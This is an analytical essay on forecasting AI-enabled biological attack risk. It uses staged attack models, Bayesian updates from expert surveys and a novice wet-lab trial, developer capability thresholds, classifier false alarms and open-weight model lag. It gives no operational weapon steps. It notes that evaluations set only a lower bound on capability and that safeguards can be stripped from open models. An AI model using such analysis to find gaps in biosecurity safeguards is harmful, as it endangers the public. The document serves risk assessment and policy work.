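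The number of attempts may also change. *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism* recommends measuring capability by how much time and other resources success takes, instead of treating it as something people either have or lack. Righetti compares a project that takes a year and has a 1% chance of success with one that takes three months and has a 20% chance. If people could keep trying, the first would take an average of 100 years of work per success and the second 15 months. The second would probably attract more people.

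In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths start at about 2,000 a year. They stay below 10,000 if the laboratory success rate of science and engineering graduates rises from 1% to about 10%, and below 33,000 if the share who try rises to one in a million. With both changes, they rise above 100,000. Righetti says that other bottlenecks limit the effect of each change alone, but the roughly tenfold rise in graduates' success rate increases deaths less than tenfold mainly because the other groups' success rates stay the same.

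Olvera gives a good reason to doubt that attempts would rise much. AI also makes it easier to plan bombings, chemical attacks and cyberattacks, so someone choosing between weapons may have no new reason to choose a biological one. Attempts and success therefore need separate estimates. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) separates them when considering how wars between smaller powers could spread AI capabilities to terrorists. It calls a higher success rate highly likely, greater severity a realistic possibility and more attempts unlikely.

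### When does a bottleneck justify a low prior?

A model that outperforms experts at one stage of an attack can multiply the overall chance of success by at most $1/p$, where $p$ is the chance of passing that stage without AI. Some people overstate the risk by treating one impressive result as if it were the whole attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommends analysing the whole chain for this reason. It also concluded that the evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk, but that conclusion concerned the models of 2024 and is now more out of date than the recommendation.

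A bottleneck justifies a low prior if its own probability is low enough to keep the total small even when every other stage is certain to succeed. The hard stages in the abstract attack are not that improbable. With every other stage certain, they give each attempt a 4% chance of success, so four attempts a year have a 15% chance of producing at least one success. If the two hard stages had probabilities of 1% each, that yearly chance would be 0.04%. The low probability must also hold for the most capable attackers, there must be no easier way around the stage, and the number of attempts must stay modest, which it does not in ransomware.

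None of this supports the claim that AI can't raise the risk by much. That claim holds only if the stages AI improves are already easy, or if the attackers it helps still fail at other stages almost every time.

The prior should also account for the forecaster's confidence in the bottleneck. Suppose the two hard stages probably each have a 0.01 chance of success, but there is a 10% chance that AI has already raised each to 0.5, and the other four stages are at 0.9. If AI has raised them, four attempts in a year would have about a 51% chance of producing at least one success. The prior for a successful attack is then about 5% a year, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the bottleneck has gone.

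Failed tests can't easily remove that last 10%. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish a minimum for what a model can do, but not a maximum. A model that fails at a hard stage might succeed with better prompting or tools. A low prior is easier to justify when the stage depends on something a better model doesn't supply, such as a physical resource that other people control and monitor.

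## How far should new evidence move that prior?

People can say in advance how much a finding would change their estimate. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to do this for the chance that people cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

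The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* covered 13 scenarios for AI's abilities, and most experts expected the abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. OpenAI's o3 matched a group of top virologists on the troubleshooting test by April 2025, about five years before the early end of that range. AI had probably also gained a second ability on the list, giving strong answers to long questions about biological risk.

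Should the experts then have replaced 0.3% with 1.5%? If $q$ is the chance they gave to the ability arriving in time, and $r$ is the risk without it, a consistent forecaster's numbers satisfy

$$0.3\% = q \times 1.5\% + (1-q)\,r.$$

Since $r$ can't be negative, $q$ can be at most 20%, which is consistent with the view of people who expected the ability after 2030. Once the ability has arrived, $q$ is 1 and the estimate should be 1.5%.

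Yet when the institute surveyed another panel, after o3's result, the median was 0.3% again. The panels had different members, so this doesn't prove that anybody failed to update, but the second question was slightly broader, which should have raised the answer. The imagined result seems to have moved people more than the real one, the opposite of Yudkowsky's complaint about stage models, which was that imagining a surprise moves people less than being surprised. Experts who pictured AI passing the test by early 2026 may also have pictured faster progress in general, and raised their estimates partly for that reason. The test may also have looked less important once a model had passed it and nothing much had happened.

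### What forecasters learned from the laboratory trial

The second panel had 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe how they predicted the result of Active Site's trial with novices. These are the median forecasts of how many participants would finish all three core tasks:

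| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, but mostly because they overestimated how well novices would do. Their median forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply that AI would double it. Hong and colleagues estimated a gain close to a third when they pooled the individual tasks. The groups were small and none of the differences between them was statistically significant, so the ranking is only suggestive.

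People often overestimate effects. DellaVigna and Vivalt (*Forecasting Social Science*, 2025) studied forecasts for 100 research projects and found that, on average, people expected larger effects than the experiments produced. Expertise in a field didn't make forecasts more accurate, and more confident forecasters did worse.

Three months after the first survey, when they knew the trial's result, 65 of the 77 forecasters gave new estimates of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of those 65, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's result best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

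These changes are small compared with the disagreement at the start, when the middle half of the panel's forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. That range narrowed a lot in the second survey, perhaps partly because the panelists had also seen one another's forecasts.

Parry and colleagues also asked how a future trial's results would change the estimate. If 25% of novices finished with AI and 5% without it, the median risk would be 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift would slightly more than double the risk. If half of the novices finished, the median would be 1.3%. A straight line through these answers gives a risk of about 0.2% even if no novice finished. This is plausible because the question also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by people who are already skilled.

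### Why an old null result moves a new forecast only a little

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence justifies. If $U$ is the claim that AI gives a large uplift and $E$ is the evidence, then

$$\frac{P(U \mid E)}{P(\text{not } U \mid E)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not } U)} \times \frac{P(E \mid U)}{P(E \mid \text{not } U)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Let $U$ be the claim that mid-2025 models triple a novice's odds of finishing. A trial of this size would have found no significant effect about 27% of the time if $U$ were true, and about 95% of the time if AI made no difference. The likelihood ratio is 0.27/0.95, or 0.28, so someone who had given $U$ a 50% chance should now give it 22%.

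That is a big change of mind about models from 2025, but a forecast for 2028 depends on the models available then. I'll call the same claim about those models $V$. If the 2025 models could triple the odds, the 2028 models almost certainly can. If the 2025 models couldn't, I'll assume for illustration a 60% chance that the 2028 models can.

 The chance of $V$ then starts at 80% and falls to 69%. In general,

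$$\text{change in } P(V) = \text{change in } P(U) \times \left[P(V \mid U) - P(V \mid \text{not } U)\right].$$

The bracket shrinks as models improve faster. For example, if new models had a 90% chance of giving the uplift even though the old ones didn't, the same null result would lower $P(V)$ by only about three percentage points.

Ignoring the result altogether would be wrong. Anyone who would have raised their estimate if the result had shown a large uplift has to lower it at least slightly when the result shows none, because otherwise their estimates could only go up.

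The result for the internet-only group also stays relevant for longer, because new models don't change what people can do without them. METR (2026) counts this baseline among the trial's main gains, since experts had disagreed so much about what novices can do. Novices did worse without AI than forecasters had expected, which probably justifies a good part of the fall from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The panel's forecasts for repeat trials are harder to defend. The median forecaster expected 7% of novices with AI to finish in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The 2026 figure is roughly the share of people who finished without AI. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and correct advice might have doubled the number who completed the assembly task. The forecasters may have underestimated these newer models after overestimating how much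 the 2025 models would help.

### Which evidence is worth most?

Evidence is informative when it would be likely if the claim were true and unlikely if it were false. Another high score on a biology test is therefore weak evidence that a model can get a novice through the laboratory work. AI already outperforms experts on most of these tests, so the next model will probably score well either way. Low scores used to be more useful because they helped developers rule out serious risk.

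End-to-end trials are better because they include steps that nobody thought to test. But few people finish, so a trial the size of Active Site's would probably miss even a doubling of the completion rate. With the same number of people, a one-sided test would detect a doubling at the assembly step, from 16% to 32%, about three times in four. Measuring the step that currently limits people can therefore give a clearer answer, but researchers have to identify the right step, and it may change when the models do.

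Real attempts are the most direct evidence, but a year without a catastrophe should barely change a forecaster's estimate of a rare risk. It would take about 57 years without an epidemic to halve the odds that the yearly risk is 1.5% rather than 0.3%.

Forecasters could learn much more from a failed attack than from a year without incidents. Investigators might find out which steps the attacker used AI for, whether its advice was right, and where the plan failed. One documented case in which AI got an untrained person past a step that usually stops novices should move the estimate more than a year of benchmark results. Such cases occur all the time in cyberattacks, which is a good reason to update faster about cybercrime than about epidemics.

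### A forecast from 2023

In July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a US Senate subcommittee a forecast about biological misuse (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). He said that AI could already supply some of the difficult steps that people can't find in textbooks, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that AI would "be able to fill in all the missing pieces" if nobody put safeguards in place.

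The period ended in July 2026 without an AI-enabled epidemic. That doesn't refute the forecast, which was about ability and was conditional on a lack of safeguards, which developers did add. The laboratory trial is a fairer test because its participants used models without the usual filters. It took place at the early end of Amodei's range, and its result went against the forecast, since the 2025 models didn't get more novices through the core tasks.

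Amodei's forecast looks better at the later end of its range. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it thought that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. This is a company's judgement of its own product, and it falls well short of "all the missing pieces". Still, as a forecast of when the ability would become a serious concern, Amodei's testimony was better than that of the experts who, in a survey two years later, expected the abilities they were asked about to emerge after 2030. Amodei gave no probability, though, so we can't say how confident he should have been.

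### Deciding before anyone can prove it

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer plans to apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the expert talent whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

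Anthropic treats its leading models as having crossed CB-1 but has been less sure about CB-2. In June 2026 it called the decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September it again judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and released the public version with the same biological safeguards as before. Anthropic also revised the threshold between the two decisions, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), which makes them harder to compare.

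In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and quoted some of the evidence. In two research exercises, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

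Mowshowitz worries that there will one day be a step change, perhaps because somebody finds a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." Mowshowitz also wanted to know what score would have triggered the threshold. The doubt is reasonable if poor judgement is the last bottleneck, because feasibility scores could then stay low through several releases and rise sharply after one improvement. Testing judgement separately would give more warning than an overall score.

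Developers therefore have to decide while the answer is uncertain. The first survey gives a rough idea of the stakes. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required suppliers of genetic material to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI.

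For an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths, the difference of 0.85 percentage points comes to at least 850 expected deaths a year. If there is only a 20% chance that AI has this ability, and the measures do no good if it doesn't, they still prevent at least 170 expected deaths a year. This estimate is crude because it treats one median expert's answers as the true risks. But it shows why safeguards can be worth having even if a developer thinks a model probably hasn't crossed the threshold. They are worth having when the harm they would prevent, multiplied by the chance that they are needed, outweighs their drawbacks.

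### The cost of false alarms

Broad safeguards can block a lot of harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Anthropic launched the model, it blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to an older, weaker model. Some users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless work. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its classifiers, the small AI systems that flag risky requests, and cut these blocks by about 85%. This implies that most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary by Anthropic's new standard.

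Even an accurate classifier raises many false alarms when dangerous requests are rare. If one biology question in 100,000 is dangerous, a classifier that catches 99% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block about 1,000 harmless questions for each dangerous one. Making the rules more precise is difficult because the same work can serve harmless or dangerous purposes. For instance, developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against.

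Developers can reduce the burden of safeguards by applying different ones to different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a public model with strong biology safeguards and a version with fewer, which biomedical research organisations can apply to use. Building safeguards early also helps. METR argues that developers should do this before a trial shows the need, because good classifiers take months to develop and real customer use helps reduce false alarms.

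### The case for waiting

People who would rather wait for evidence of harm have a better case than their critics often admit. More than once, the warnings have gone beyond what experiments showed. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* describes a RAND Corporation trial with 45 participants, in which groups with a language model didn't write significantly better attack plans than groups with only the internet. The laboratory trial then found no significant effect on completed work, and the virologists made the worst predictions, though their warnings might seem to deserve the most weight. Meanwhile, precautions already impose burdens, some of them on the scientists who develop vaccines and treatments.

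Waiting can also add little risk if the decision is reversible. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards as soon as a trial finds a problem. The survey's figures imply that going without the full set of measures for three months would add about 0.2 percentage points to the risk, even if AI already had the dangerous ability. Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to have that ability yet could reasonably prefer to run the trial first. METR accepts a version of this argument, saying that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely and the developer can still change the safeguards.

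The argument for waiting for evidence of harm works well when harms are frequent and limited, as with most online fraud, because people can learn from early losses what to fix. It works much less well for an epidemic, because the first evidence would be the catastrophe itself. Those who favour waiting could answer this objection by naming an earlier trigger, such as a large uplift at the limiting step or a serious attempt that relied on AI. They would also have to show that a response after the trigger could still work, which depends on who has the model by then.

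### How long before open models catch up?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. Amodei warned in 2023 that attackers might repurpose such models once they became powerful enough. When the experts estimated 0.4%, they also assumed that the most capable models would be required to stay closed.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the leading closed models, and the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can complete. In its fit, that length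 doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about 11 months, though estimates of doubling times have changed quickly before.

All of these lags come from benchmarks, and the lag in useful help with laboratory work could be longer or shorter. If that lag is about three months, a closed model's safeguards provide about three months of protection after the model crosses a threshold. Active Site's participants spent eight weeks in the laboratory, and a team of four needed more than a year to set up the trial. A trial that began only when a closed model appeared would probably finish after an open model had caught up.

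Measures outside the model, such as screening by suppliers, can keep working after that, but they take time to introduce. If a screening law takes 18 months to pass and take effect, and open models follow closed ones by three months, lawmakers have to start 15 months before the first closed model crosses the threshold. Snell and colleagues' best fine-tuning forecasts gave about a year's notice.
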